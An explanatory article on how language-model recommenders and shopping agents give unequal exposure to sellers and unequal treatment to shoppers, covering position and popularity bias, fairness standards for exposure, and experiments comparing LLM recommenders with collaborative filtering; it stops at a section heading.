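# Bias in product recommendation by language models: unequal exposure for sellers and shoppers

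## How language models recommend products from shopper data, and what unequal exposure means

A recommender system is software that selects which few items a user will see from a catalogue too large to browse. Online shops have long relied on collaborative filtering, which suggests items chosen by customers with similar purchase records. In a language-model recommender, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) generates, ranks or chooses the items. Its output depends on both the shop's records and any associations between people, brands and goods in the training text.

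Bias in such a system can hurt both providers and shoppers. A provider (the seller, brand, venue or author behind an item) may get fewer places in the lists than a comparable rival. A shopper may get different, poorer or more expensive suggestions because of her sex, age, race or income.

### Three designs

The simplest design leaves the language model unchanged and puts the shopper's interaction history (what she has bought, rated or clicked) into the prompt as text. A whole catalogue does not fit in a prompt, so a retriever, a program that needs less computation, first selects a short list of candidates, which the language model then ranks. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) built this pipeline for films and for Amazon book data. LightGCN, a collaborative-filtering method, picked 15, 25 or 50 candidates, and a small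 open model ranked them using the user's history. The design is convenient for experiments because the language model needs no further training.

The second design adds fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, here on interaction histories. *RecGPT Technical Report* (RecGPT Team, 2025) describes a system of this kind that runs on the home page of the Chinese shopping app Taobao. A Taobao user has on average more than 37,000 recorded actions. Software discards ordinary clicks, keeps purchases, favourites, searches and detailed product views, and shortens each item to little more than a name, category and brand. One fine-tuned model turns that text, together with attributes such as age, gender and location, into a list of about 16 interests per user. A second turns the interests into at least 50 "item tags", short descriptions of goods the user might want, such as waterproof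 non-slip hiking boots. A retrieval system then matches the tags to real products, taking into account what similar users did, and a conventional ranking stage orders them. The language models strongly influence which kinds of goods can reach the ranking stage, but they do not set the final order. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) and *RecGPT-Mobile* (2026) describe later versions of Taobao's system, the second of which moves the analysis of the user's intent onto the phone.

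In the third design, an assistant or agent searches a catalogue on request and draws on whatever it has stored about the user. Amazon's version is Alexa for Shopping, which was called Rufus until May 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that more than 400 million customers used it in the twelve months to October. According to Amazon's description of Rufus, a router sends each question to one of several models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model), and the assistant searches the catalogue, customer reviews and press articles and stores a record of the customer's shopping. When Amazon announced the new name, it said it also stores details on family members, pets, interests and diet, which customers can inspect and correct.

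OpenAI's ChatGPT works across shops and has no purchase history of its own. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, it selects products using the query, the user's saved memory and custom instructions, data such as price and description from merchants and other third parties, and the answer the model generates before it considers any new search results. A more thorough mode, described in OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT*, also asks the user questions and uses information from past conversations. An agent with access to a mailbox can use emails in the same way. The amount of shopping already done through general assistants is disputed. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October 2026 that few customers do much shopping this way, but Constantin also notes that Meta calls shopping the top use of Muse, the agent that Amazon had blocked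 a month earlier.

### From a purchase record to a ranked list

Ruth, an invented shopper, is 61 and wants a kettle. Her record at the shop lists forty purchases, including compost, a large-print crossword book and several parcels sent to the hospital where she works. Software writes the record out as text, puts her age, gender and town above it, adds 25 kettles from the retriever and asks the model to rank them for her.

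The history is skewed before the model receives it. Ruth could only buy what shops showed her, so her forty purchases lean towards goods that were already selling well. The profile fields above the history are identity cues, which are statements of a user's gender, age, race or similar traits, and a system may be designed to use them. The RecGPT Team's examples of bad output include a calcium supplement for the elderly, suggested to a 20-year-old user with no relevant history. Few people would object to dropping that suggestion. A model that dropped power tools from a woman's list on the same principle would be applying a stereotype, but nothing in the mechanism distinguishes this case from the first.

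Deleting the fields only partly helps, because a model can infer the withheld attributes from proxies, which are signals the shop still lets it use. The large-print book hints at Ruth's age, and the hospital address hints at her occupation and income. Names, writing style and emails can also be proxies. For example, a model may infer wealth from emails.

Retrieval comes next, and it is the harshest step for sellers, because a kettle outside the 25 candidates can't be recommended, however well it would have suited Ruth. In ChatGPT, the outcome depends partly on how product data reaches the system. According to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), merchants send in their catalogues through a shared format, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Target, Sephora and Best Buy had joined by March 2026, and data from merchants on the shop-building service Shopify is included automatically.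 A small maker that uses neither route depends on information about it from the web and other third parties.

The model then ranks the products, and its pre-training text influences the order. A brand mentioned in thousands of reviews and "best kettle" articles has an advantage over one that the training text barely covered, even if the prompt describes both equally well. ChatGPT uses an answer it generates before any search, so what it learned in pre-training can directly affect the results.

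The order in which the prompt lists the kettles affects their ranking, though it should not. Bito and colleagues gave three small models the same candidates in 20 shuffled orders and extracted the rankings without randomness, so only the shuffling could change the result. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. On Amazon books, with 25 candidates, the average was between 0.62 and 0.70. The direction of the effect varies by model. In Bito and colleagues' film data, one of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B, put candidates from the start of the prompt near the top less often than later ones. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) found the reverse for DeepSeek-R1 on musical instruments, where the right item ranked better when listed first in the prompt than when listed tenth or twentieth.

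Shopping agents show the same weakness on web pages. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store with eight products on a page and randomly shuffled positions, prices, ratings and labels 500 times for each of eight product categories. Based on their fitted coefficients, an item in the top row was about 3.4 times as likely to be bought as an identical one directly below it with Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 times with GPT-4.1 and 1.4 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those models are now out of date, and the pattern could change between versions even then: when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the advantage moved from the bottom row to the top. Instructing the agents to ignore position made no significant difference. Such effects fall on sellers at random if the list is in random order, but they systematically disadvantage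 other sellers when the retriever puts bestsellers in the favoured positions.

In the survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort the causes of bias into four groups, all of which apply to Ruth's case. Social and attribute bias comes from cues such as her age, stated or inferred. Linguistic and knowledge bias comes from associations in the pre-training text. Data and propensity bias comes from popularity skews and uneven histories, and system and optimisation bias from choices such as the wording of the prompt, the order of candidates and the handling of feedback. The groups overlap, and an inferred occupation could go under either of the first two. Ma and colleagues report that most work on social bias concerns users. Social bias against providers is "rarely studied explicitly", which they attribute to the difficulty of measuring it,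 since data on the gender or race of the people behind a product seldom exists.

### Exposure and rank

Exposure is the share of recommendation slots that an item, seller or group receives. A plain count treats the first slot and the tenth alike, although most people look only at the top of a list. Researchers therefore often weight each slot by its rank. A common weight is 1/log2(1+rank), which gives 1 for the first slot, 0.63 for the second, 0.50 for the third, then 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. This formula is a convention from search engine evaluation, and attention may fall much more steeply on a phone screen or in a spoken answer.

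Singh and Joachims (2018) use a hypothetical hiring example in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* to show how weighting by position magnifies small gaps in relevance. The same calculation applies to products. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Each score is the share of employers who would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts the men in the first three places, with an average weight of 0.71 compared with 0.39 for the women. The women therefore get 45% less exposure, although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower. (The paper gives 30%, which is closer to the absolute gap of 0.32.)

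With language models, exposure can look even on average across many lists while each list is close to arbitrary. One correction method that Bito and colleagues tried on films evened out exposure across prompt positions, but for Llama-3.2-3B the agreement between shuffled runs fell to 0.12. Exposure also narrows when an agent buys on the user's behalf, because the list shrinks to one product. In the mock store of Allouah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model in 45% of its fitness-watch purchases, against about 25% for the other two models, and some stapler brands never sold.

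### Why a few products sell so much, and how the data feeds itself

Purchase counts in almost any shop are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few products account for a large part of sales and many others sell rarely. One reason is that sales are the product of several factors, namely how many people want that kind of thing, what share of them come across this particular one, and what share of those buy it. A product three times as strong as its rival on each factor sells 27 times as much. Sales also bring reviews, which bring visibility and then more sales. Automated buyers add to this cycle, as all three agents in the mock store favoured products with more reviews.

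A recommender trained on such data also influences the data it is later trained on. Suppose two identical kettles sold 51 and 49 units last month and the system ranks them by sales. If purchases follow the rank weights, the next hundred sales split 61 to 39. The gap in the training data has grown from 2 to 22, although the kettles are identical. With two products, the split stays at 61 to 39. In a real catalogue, most products rank too low to get any exposure, so they generate no data that could correct the mistake.

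Taobao updates the model that writes its item tags every two weeks, using users' clicks and purchases from the previous 14 days, some of which its own recommendations prompted. The RecGPT Team's report criticises older systems for this kind of feedback loop, in which they "learn clicks from clicks", and the team's training procedure samples the data so that dominant product categories do not crowd out the rest. This evens out categories, but the data can still be split unevenly among sellers within a category. In a live test in June 2025, the company found that page views spread further to less popular items than under its previous system. It published only normalised figures, grouped by item popularity, so they do not show how small sellers fared. A language model can therefore weaken the feedback loop as well as strengthen it, and measurement is needed to tell which happens.

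### Three standards of fair exposure

The claim that exposure is unequal means little until we specify what it should equal. Suppose three sellers, A, B and C, each offer one kettle, and every shopper gets the same list, with A first, B second and C third. The table's figures for past sales and relevance are invented. Relevance is the share of shoppers each kettle would suit, scaled so that the three shares add up to 100%.

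| Seller | Rank-weighted exposure | Equal shares | Share of past sales | Share of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47% | 33% | 70% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 23% | 33% | 10% | 40% |

Seller C gets too little exposure under the first standard, more than twice its due under the second, and far too little under the third. Seller A is at the top of every list but could still argue that its past sales entitle it to more exposure.

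The equal-shares standard, called demographic parity when it compares groups, ignores differences in quality. There is a case for it when the measure of quality is in doubt. The overview *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) states the underlying assumption that measured merit fails to reflect true merit. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, recommend equal attention when one suspects that a ranking is biased but cannot confidently correct it. Applying the standard also requires choosing whether to equalise exposure across products or sellers. Equal shares per product favour a seller with 400 listings over one with four, while equal shares per seller favour the smaller seller's individual products.

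Under the standard of matching past behaviour, the mix of recommendations should resemble the mix in the data. If little-known brands make up 30% of what Ruth has bought, they should make up about 30% of what she is offered. Measurements of popularity bias usually follow this logic, since the term means recommending popular items more often than the user's own history warrants. The standard respects what people chose and doesn't require judging which products deserve exposure. Its weakness is that earlier recommendations influence what people buy, so a system that matches their history perfectly also preserves any distortions that earlier systems introduced.

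The third standard ties exposure to relevance or merit. Biega and colleagues define it for individuals, requiring that the attention an item receives, divided by its relevance, be the same for every item. A single list cannot achieve this, because attention falls with rank at a fixed rate regardless of relevance. They therefore add up each item's attention and relevance over many lists, and measure unfairness as the absolute difference between the two totals, summed across all items. In the kettle example, A and C could take turns in the first two places while B stays third. A and C would then each get 38% of the exposure and B would get 23%, close to the figures in the relevance column. More recent work, such as *What's in a Query* (2025), still uses the logarithmic weight and balances exposure over time. In a variant described in the overview *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021),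 clicks rather than exposure should be proportional to relevance.

Merit is the most intuitive of the three standards for shopping, but it has the weakest data behind it. Biega and colleagues treat the system's own predicted relevance as the best available proxy for merit. A shop bases its predictions largely on clicks and purchases, which depend on what shoppers were shown in the past, so in practice the merit standard can become the same as the historical one. Singh and Joachims doubt that any single definition of fairness can fit all applications. Anyone who claims that a model treats small brands unfairly therefore needs to say which standard they are using.

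### Different, worse and dearer recommendations

Auditors usually test for bias between shoppers with paired requests. They send two requests that are identical except for one attribute, such as the same forty purchases with "female, 61" in one and "male, 61" in the other, and compare the recommended lists. The attribute is the only systematic cause a difference can have, but lists can also differ by chance because many assistants return a somewhat different list each time they answer. If two ten-item lists share eight items, their overlap, counted as shared items divided by all distinct items, is 8/12, or 0.67. Two runs of the identical request might overlap no more than that. Auditors therefore have to repeat both versions many times and check whether lists differ more between the versions than within each. Ma and colleagues complain that many studies report a single run.

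Even a reliable difference in recommendations is not necessarily unfair. Ruth's kettle list may change with her age because older buyers tend to like lighter kettles, and she may welcome the change. Ma and colleagues make the same point about tests that count changed items, since a change may reflect a legitimate difference in preference. Identical lists can also be unfair, because they can serve one group badly if its tastes differ from the majority's.

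To show that recommendations are worse for one group, an auditor needs a measure of benefit. A common one is the hit rate, the share of users who were recommended at least one item that they later chose or that the experimenter had held back for testing. If the hit rate is 25% for men and 20% for women, women benefit less by this measure, whether or not their lists differ. But the hit rate can miss bias carried over from earlier recommenders, because those recommenders influenced the purchases held back for testing. For example, if an earlier system steered a shopper to buy pink razors, a new system that recommends pink razors to her is credited with a hit.

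More expensive recommendations are easier to count but harder to judge, because a higher average price may buy better goods. A fair comparison therefore holds the product constant, or at least the need and the quality. Higher overall spending does not show that shoppers are overpaying. By Jassy's figures, American customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who do not, but people with large orders may simply be more inclined to use it. Overpayment can also occur without bias against a group. In trials that Allouah and colleagues ran, GPT-4.1 had no information about the shopper, yet it missed the slightly cheaper of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time. Bias against groups becomes a concern when the prices shoppers see depend on their profiles. The first price ChatGPT displays for a product usually comes from the first merchant in its ranking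 and may not be the lowest. OpenAI expects to personalise that ranking further, so two shoppers who ask for the same kettle could see different prices first.

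## Popular items: a prompted model and a fine-tuned model compared with older recommenders

Two experiments from 2024 disagree less than they appear to about whether language models favour popular items more than older recommenders do. In one, researchers put people's film histories into the prompts of commercial models and measured less popularity bias than in most collaborative filtering. In the other, researchers fine-tuned an open model on film and game histories, and its first recommendation heavily favoured the most popular titles. The models are long out of date, but both designs are still in use.

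### Popular candidates near the top of the list

Before either experiment, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether popularity affects a language model's rankings in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Rankers for Recommender Systems*. They gave GPT-3.5 a user's history and 20 candidates to rank, using film ratings from MovieLens-1M and Amazon reviews of video games. One candidate was the item the user chose next, and the other 19 were random. They measured popularity by how often an item appeared in the dataset, because its mentions in the model's training text are difficult to count. The model tended to rank more frequent items higher.

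Accuracy also dropped sharply when the right item was among the last few candidates in the prompt, the same kind of weakness that Bito and colleagues later measured. Merging three rankings of shuffled candidates improved accuracy on both datasets. As Hou and colleagues cut the user's history from 50 items towards five, accuracy rose and the top-ranked items became less popular. They guess that a long history overwhelms the model and makes its rankings less personal.

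Popularity was a useful clue in the test, so GPT-3.5's preference for popular games is not yet evidence of popularity bias. Ranking the Amazon games by popularity alone put the right one first 28% of the time, against 5% for guessing, because a shopper's next game is more likely to be a well-known one than a random one from the catalogue. GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt was right 30% of the time. Showing that its preference is excessive would require comparing its choices with each user's earlier purchases.

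### Popularity measured against the user's own history

Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, made that comparison for films. All three worked at Amazon. They took the number of ratings a film had received as its popularity. Plain averages of such counts are unreliable, because the distribution is so heavy-tailed that a single blockbuster can shift the result. They therefore took the logarithm of each count before averaging, and called the result the log popularity difference:

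log popularity difference = average log(ratings) of the recommended films − average log(ratings) of the films in the user's history

Suppose a user has watched three films with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 ratings. The natural logarithms of these counts are 4.61, 6.91 and 9.21, which average 6.91. The recommender suggests films with 1,000, 10,000 and 10,000 ratings, whose logarithms average 8.44. The difference, calculated before rounding, is 1.535. Since e^1.535 is about 4.6, the typical recommended film, measured by the geometric mean, has 4.6 times as many ratings as the typical film in the history. Swapping the history and the recommendations gives −1.535. An older measure, average popularity lift, lacks this symmetry because a doubling of popularity counts as +100% and a halving as −50%.

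For their test data, Lichtenberg and colleagues drew five samples of 1,000 users from MovieLens 10M, a dataset of 10 million ratings of 10,000 films. In each prompt, they listed the films a user had watched and asked for ten more, excluding any already seen or released after 2008. User-based collaborative filtering finds the 30 users with the most similar tastes and recommends what they watched. Item-based filtering recommends films similar to those the user has seen.

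| Recommender | Log popularity difference | Top-ten hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | 1.455 | 0.014 |
| Item-based collaborative filtering | 0.957 | 0.282 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.682 | 0.067 |
| User-based collaborative filtering | 0.630 | 0.411 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0.565 | 0.057 |
| GPT-4 | 0.392 | 0.081 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.377 | 0.054 |

All of these systems recommended films more popular than the ones people had watched. GPT-4's typical recommendation had about 1.5 times as many ratings as the typical film in the history, compared with 1.9 times for user-based collaborative filtering. Of the four language models, only GPT-3.5 had a ratio above 1.9.

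However, GPT-4 was much less accurate than user-based collaborative filtering, scoring a hit for 8% of users compared with 41%. Part of this gap arises because the collaborative filter learned from the ratings of many users, while each prompt contained only one user's history. A recommender can easily avoid popular films if it does not have to be accurate. Random picks, for example, scored −4.02 on the popularity measure and almost never hit. It is unknown whether a language model as accurate as the collaborative filter would still favour popular films less.

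### Asking the model for less popular films

Lichtenberg and colleagues tried to reduce popularity bias by changing the prompt. Their milder instruction told the models to match the average popularity of the films the user had watched, recommending blockbusters to fans of blockbusters and niche films to everyone else. GPT-4's log popularity difference fell only from 0.392 to 0.341, and its top-ten hit rate fell from 0.081 to 0.065. Claude 2.1 had the largest proportional drop in log popularity difference, from 0.377 to 0.181, while its hit rate fell from 0.054 to 0.044. Claude Instant lost no accuracy, but its bias barely changed.

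The blunter instruction, "Recommend indie, niche, or less well-known movies, avoiding mainstream blockbusters," pushed GPT-4 to −0.972, meaning the typical recommendation had 38% as many ratings as the typical film in the history. The hit rate fell to 0.005, or one user in 200. That figure probably overstates the loss, because people mostly watch films they have heard of, so an obscure film that a user would have enjoyed still counts as a miss. Even so, the milder instruction corrected little and the blunter one overshot, and Lichtenberg and colleagues suggest searching for wordings in between.

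### A fine-tuned model and group unfairness

In *Item-side Fairness of Large Language Model-based Recommendation System*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's open language model, on interaction histories from MovieLens 1M and from Steam, a shop for computer games. They measured group unfairness as a group's share of the recommendations minus its share of past interactions.

If a shop's large sellers made 60% of past sales, its medium-sized sellers 30% and its small sellers 10%, but its recommendations go 75% to large sellers, 20% to medium-sized ones and 5% to small ones, group unfairness is +15, −10 and −5 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues summarise these figures by their average size, ignoring signs, which is 10 points here, and by the gap between the most and least favoured groups, which is 25 points. For their own test, they ranked all titles by popularity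 and divided them into five equal-sized groups.

In the fine-tuned system, BIGRec, the language model writes the title of one film or game. Software then turns that title into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and fills the recommendation list with the catalogue titles whose embeddings are closest. The comparison system was SASRec, a conventional model that predicts a user's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones. The table gives average group unfairness in percentage points for lists of one, five and 20 items. It also includes two corrections, reweighting and reranking, discussed below.

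| Data | System | 1 item | 5 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | SASRec | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Films | BIGRec | 10.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Films | BIGRec, reweighted | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Films | BIGRec, reranked | 10.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Games | SASRec | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Games | BIGRec | 4.1 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Games | BIGRec, reweighted | 3.7 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Games | BIGRec, reranked | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

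When each model recommended a single item, BIGRec matched past shares much less closely than SASRec on both datasets. BIGRec gave the most popular fifth of titles more than their past share and the other four-fifths less. On films, BIGRec's recommendations moved closer to past shares as the list grew, and with 20 items they were closer than SASRec's.

On Steam, the longer lists erred in the opposite direction. The most popular fifth of games went from being recommended too often to too rarely, and with 20 items the gap between the most and least favoured groups reached 30.5 points, compared with 4.5 for SASRec. This happened because the matching step compares only text and ignores sales. Most titles in any catalogue are obscure, so most near matches are too. Past play on Steam was also more concentrated on the top group than film viewing was, which left more room to under-recommend it. Makers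 of little-known games gain exposure this way, but a place in the list that depends on the wording of a title has little to do with how well the game suits the player.

The single-item lists are therefore the best evidence about the language model itself. The title the model wrote was already in the catalogue in 99.7% of cases for films and 99.1% for games, so the matching step rarely changed it. Jiang and colleagues also let the language model supply all five items using beam search, which keeps the most probable outputs. Unfairness then rose in every comparison except the one for popularity groups on Steam, where dropping the matching step also removed the overcorrection.

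### How fine-tuning and pre-training contribute

Fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever item the user chose next. A bestseller is the right answer in many training examples, so its probability rises repeatedly. *Process-Supervised LLM Recommenders via Flow-guided Tuning* (2025) attributes the popularity bias of fine-tuned recommenders largely to this training objective. A prompted model is not trained on this objective, but *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) points out that it still depends on associations with popularity from pre-training. The architecture may also contribute. *LLM Biases* (2026), a theoretical analysis, suggests that attention, the mechanism that weights the parts of a model's input, can favour whatever already occurs often.

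Jiang and colleagues tested the influence of pre-training by deleting films in five genres (documentary, crime, romance, action and comedy) from the fine-tuning data and measuring what the newly trained model recommended. It still recommended some of the deleted films. Without any comedies in its fine-tuning data, it recommended *Airplane!* and *The Mighty Ducks*, which it could only have known from pre-training.

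The equivalent in a shop would be recommending a brand that appears nowhere in the sales records used for training, and cleaning those records would not remove the effect of the pre-training text. The experiment does not show how large that effect is. Films from the deleted genres appeared with only a small probability, and Jiang and colleagues say the influence of pre-training is hard to quantify. The experiment also concerned genres, where the differences from past shares were much smaller than for popularity. For the first recommendation on films, average unfairness across genres was 0.7 points for BIGRec and 0.5 for SASRec.

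### Two corrections that help at different list lengths

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts during fine-tuning. Each example consists of a history and the next item, which the model learns to predict. If the most popular fifth of titles makes up 50% of the histories but 60% of the items to predict, examples ending in those titles get a weight of 50/60, or 0.83. Reweighting reduced first-place unfairness by 5% on films and 10% on games. The effect is small partly because the weights only correct for the difference between the histories and the items to predict, so they do nothing if popular titles dominate both equally. With 20 items, reweighting slightly increased unfairness on both datasets, because it doesn't change the matching step.

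Reranking changes the matching step. Jiang and colleagues measured on separate data which groups the system recommended too often or too rarely, turned the result into a penalty between −1 and 1, and adjusted each title's distance accordingly:

adjusted distance = distance / (1 − penalty)^α, with α between 0 and 0.1

A group that has received too little exposure gets a negative penalty, which shortens the distance to its titles by up to about 7% at the highest α. On Steam, this cut average unfairness from 5.9 to 1.8 points for lists of five items and from 9.0 to 3.8 for lists of 20. On films, it increased unfairness for lists of one and five items. The penalty combines several list lengths and gives the longer ones more weight, so it can have the wrong sign for the first position.

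Neither correction reduced accuracy much. The hit rate for five-item lists stayed between 3.4% and 3.5% across the popularity tests. Later methods change training more directly. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) lists one that treats the model's own most likely outputs as negative examples and another that penalises the average popularity of the items in a list.

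### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Lichtenberg and colleagues measured lists of ten films. At that length, Jiang and colleagues also found that their language-model system, BIGRec, was closer to past behaviour than the conventional SASRec, with an average unfairness of 1.8 points against 2.9. The two studies therefore agree on lists of ten films, although BIGRec's advantage comes from its matching step. BIGRec's bad results were for the first item in the list and for the Steam data, neither of which Lichtenberg and colleagues examined.

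The older systems also differed from one another. Simple collaborative filtering draws on pools of films that contain many hits. SASRec stayed within three points of past shares on average at every list length. A language model could easily be less biased than user-based filtering and more biased than SASRec, so a claim that language models are better or worse than "traditional recommenders" means little unless it specifies which one.

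The remaining difference is between prompting and fine-tuning, which may well matter given how the training objective works, but neither group tested the same model both ways with the same measure. The first recommendation deserves the most weight in practice, and the evidence from Jiang and colleagues is more worrying there.

### What the measures miss

Both measures score a system by how closely it matches past behaviour, so they can penalise it for correcting an old distortion. For example, a shop's old recommender might have given large brands 90% of sales when shoppers choosing freely would have given them 70%. A new system that recommends large brands 90% of the time scores zero on group unfairness. One that recommends them 80% of the time appears to treat them unfairly, although it is closer to what shoppers want. The Steam correction likewise made the 20-item lists "fairer" by giving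 more places to the most popular games.

Averages over users can also hide errors that cancel out. If someone who likes obscure films is recommended blockbusters, and someone who likes blockbusters is recommended obscure films, the average log popularity difference may be zero. Pooled group shares can hide these errors too.

The results of Lichtenberg and colleagues also depend on titles that their software could not use. On average, between 0.6 and 1.4 of every ten films from the plain prompts were invalid, because they were not in MovieLens, did not exist, had already been watched or had the wrong format. The popularity measure excludes films outside the dataset because they have no rating count. Suppose the films in a user's history have an average log rating count of 7.0 and nine matched recommendations average 7.4, a difference of +0.4. If the tenth, missing film had ten ratings, including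 it would change the difference to −0.1. The language models may therefore favour popular films less than the table suggests. The table could also understate their preference for popular films, for instance when the discarded title was a blockbuster the user had already seen. When bluntly asked for niche films, GPT-3.5 produced 3.4 unusable titles in ten, and any that were real but missing from MovieLens could never count as hits.

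A recommender can match the popularity of the items in each user's history and still show all users the same few items. In *Understanding Biases in ChatGPT-based Recommender Systems*, Deldjoo (2024) measured this concentration for 610 MovieLens users with the Gini index, which is 0 when all films get equally many recommendations and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of them. For example, the index is 0.9 when 10% of the catalogue shares all the recommendations equally and the rest gets none.

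With a plain prompt, ChatGPT's index was 0.982, equivalent to showing about 170 of the 9,724 films equally often. The equivalent was about 830 films for item-based collaborative filtering and about 480 for NGCF, a method based on the network of users and films. Deldjoo concludes that ChatGPT generally treated items less fairly than the older systems, but the other three collaborative-filtering models reached the equivalent of only 80 to 100 films. The comparison may also have been uneven, because the prompts asked ChatGPT for ten films, while the figures for the list of most popular films correspond to exactly 50 shown equally often. If the older models also recommended 50 films per user, they had an advantage in variety.

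Prompts that asked for variety narrowed the range of recommendations. A request for lesser-known films reduced the spread from about 170 films to 74, and a request for "unique and unexpected" ones reduced it to 20, fewer than the list of most popular films. ChatGPT apparently recommended the same small set of surprising films to everyone. The films from these two prompts were also newer, with median release years of 2007 and 2006, compared with 1999 for the plain prompt. Some of the narrowing may come from the software, which mapped titles to their closest match in the dataset and dropped those without a good one. Still, small sellers may gain little when shoppers ask an assistant for something less obvious, since it may recommend the same few items to everyone who asks.

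Telling ChatGPT to act as a fair recommender raised the equivalent number of films from about 170 to 205. Deldjoo also reports better accuracy with such a role, but the labels in his accuracy results contradict the prompts printed with them, so it is unclear which instruction improved accuracy. Even the best prompt was less than half as accurate as recommending the most popular films. In Lichtenberg and colleagues' experiment, however, GPT-4's hit rate was nearly six times that of a popularity list. The two experiments used versions of the same film dataset, so such different results are a poor basis for predicting what would happen in a shop.

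### Newer models and shopping data

Popularity may matter less when language models recommend products than when they recommend films. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (Hu, 2025) tested models up to the generation of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice questions built from Amazon product data and MovieLens film data. In the MovieLens questions, items of below-average popularity made up 40% of the wrong answers but only 15% of the right ones. In the Amazon questions, the shares were 44.5% and 38.6%. The models were thus better at recommending popular items in both domains, but the difference was far smaller for products. One reason may be that the Amazon set included hardly any truly obscure goods, as it contained only 1,850 products with an average of about 265 recorded interactions each. The test also measures accuracy, which affects exposure only indirectly.

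Popularity bias also depends on how the language model is used. In *EchoTrace* (2026), the bias increased on all three datasets when a language model only produced additional content for a conventional recommender. When a language model generated the recommendations itself, the bias stayed the same or fell slightly. But between 4% and 13% of those recommendations were invented items, which in a shop would take places from real sellers. The study suggests that these items may explain the apparent gain in variety.

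Averages may hide a steep drop for obscure items. In response to the finding that language models have less popularity bias, *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of 37,000 runs, reports a sharp split between prominent tiers, which are easy to reach, and obscure tiers, which are almost out of reach.

### Fifteen rounds of recommendation and retraining

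All these tests measure recommendations at a single point in time, so they miss the feedback loop between recommendations and training data. Yang, Sun and colleagues simulated that loop in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), using Amazon data on about 2,400 office products and 11,900 toys and games. In each round, a recommender showed every simulated user five products. The language model Qwen3-8B played the user and picked one product based on a profile drawn from a real purchase history. The researchers added the choices to the data, retrained the recommender and repeated the process 15 times.

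They compared two conventional systems, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, OneRec and TIGER. The generative systems represent each product as a short sequence of codes and recommend it by writing those codes one at a time, much as a language model writes words. OneRec uses a fine-tuned language model, while TIGER uses the same general type of network, a Transformer, but isn't built on a large language model.

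Yang and colleagues conclude that the generating systems narrow users' recommendations less than the conventional ones do. The evidence is clear for office products, where the average overlap between two users' lists after 15 rounds was 0.22 with SASRec and 0.06 with OneRec. In lists of five, that is roughly two shared products compared with fewer than one. The results for toys were less clear, and OneRec ended with slightly more overlap than SASRec.

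The Gini index matters more for sellers, and by this measure the language model looks worse on toys. OneRec started at 0.903, as if about 1,160 of the 11,900 products shared all the exposure equally, and ended at 0.916 (about 1,000 products). Its exposure hardly became more concentrated because it was highly concentrated from the beginning. SASRec started far more evenly, at 0.598 (about 4,800 products), but reached 0.907 by the last round. Mamba4Rec finished at 0.760 (about 2,900 products) and TIGER at 0.970 (about 360). On office products, all four systems ended between 0.966 and 0.993. OneRec was the least concentrated, but its exposure was still equivalent to only about 80 of the 2,400 products.

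The narrowing also occurred inside the generating systems. A product's first code works like a broad department, since all later codes depend on it. With TIGER on office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. If the model no longer recommends anything from a department, a seller there has no chance, however well its product compares with others in that department. How a shop assigns the codes can make this worse. When Yang and colleagues derived them from purchase patterns instead of product descriptions, TIGER's recommendations on office products narrowed further, probably because the codes already reflected which products sold well. OneRec was hardly affected on the same data, and on toys, purchase-based codes narrowed some of its choices less than text-based codes did.

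The speed of these changes in the simulation does not predict their speed in a real shop. The simulated users had to choose one of the five products in every round and could not search for themselves or leave. By the end, more than half of the average user's history came from choices made in the simulation. Yang and colleagues did not calibrate these choices against real behaviour, and they ran each configuration only once.

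Larger models kept recommending a wider range of products from the catalogue. In the last round on toys, a version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters still used 233 of the 256 codes at the most detailed level, while one with 0.5 billion used 70. The advantage was weaker on office products, and 3 billion parameters is small for a language model, so the trend may not continue at the size of today's shopping assistants.

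## Well-known and little-known brands in controlled tests

A big seller may also be the better product, so measures based on sales records, such as the log popularity difference, can show whether a recommender favours big sellers but not whether the reason is fame or quality. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the product list or the request themselves, so that they know what information the model had.

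### Global and local brands in 2024

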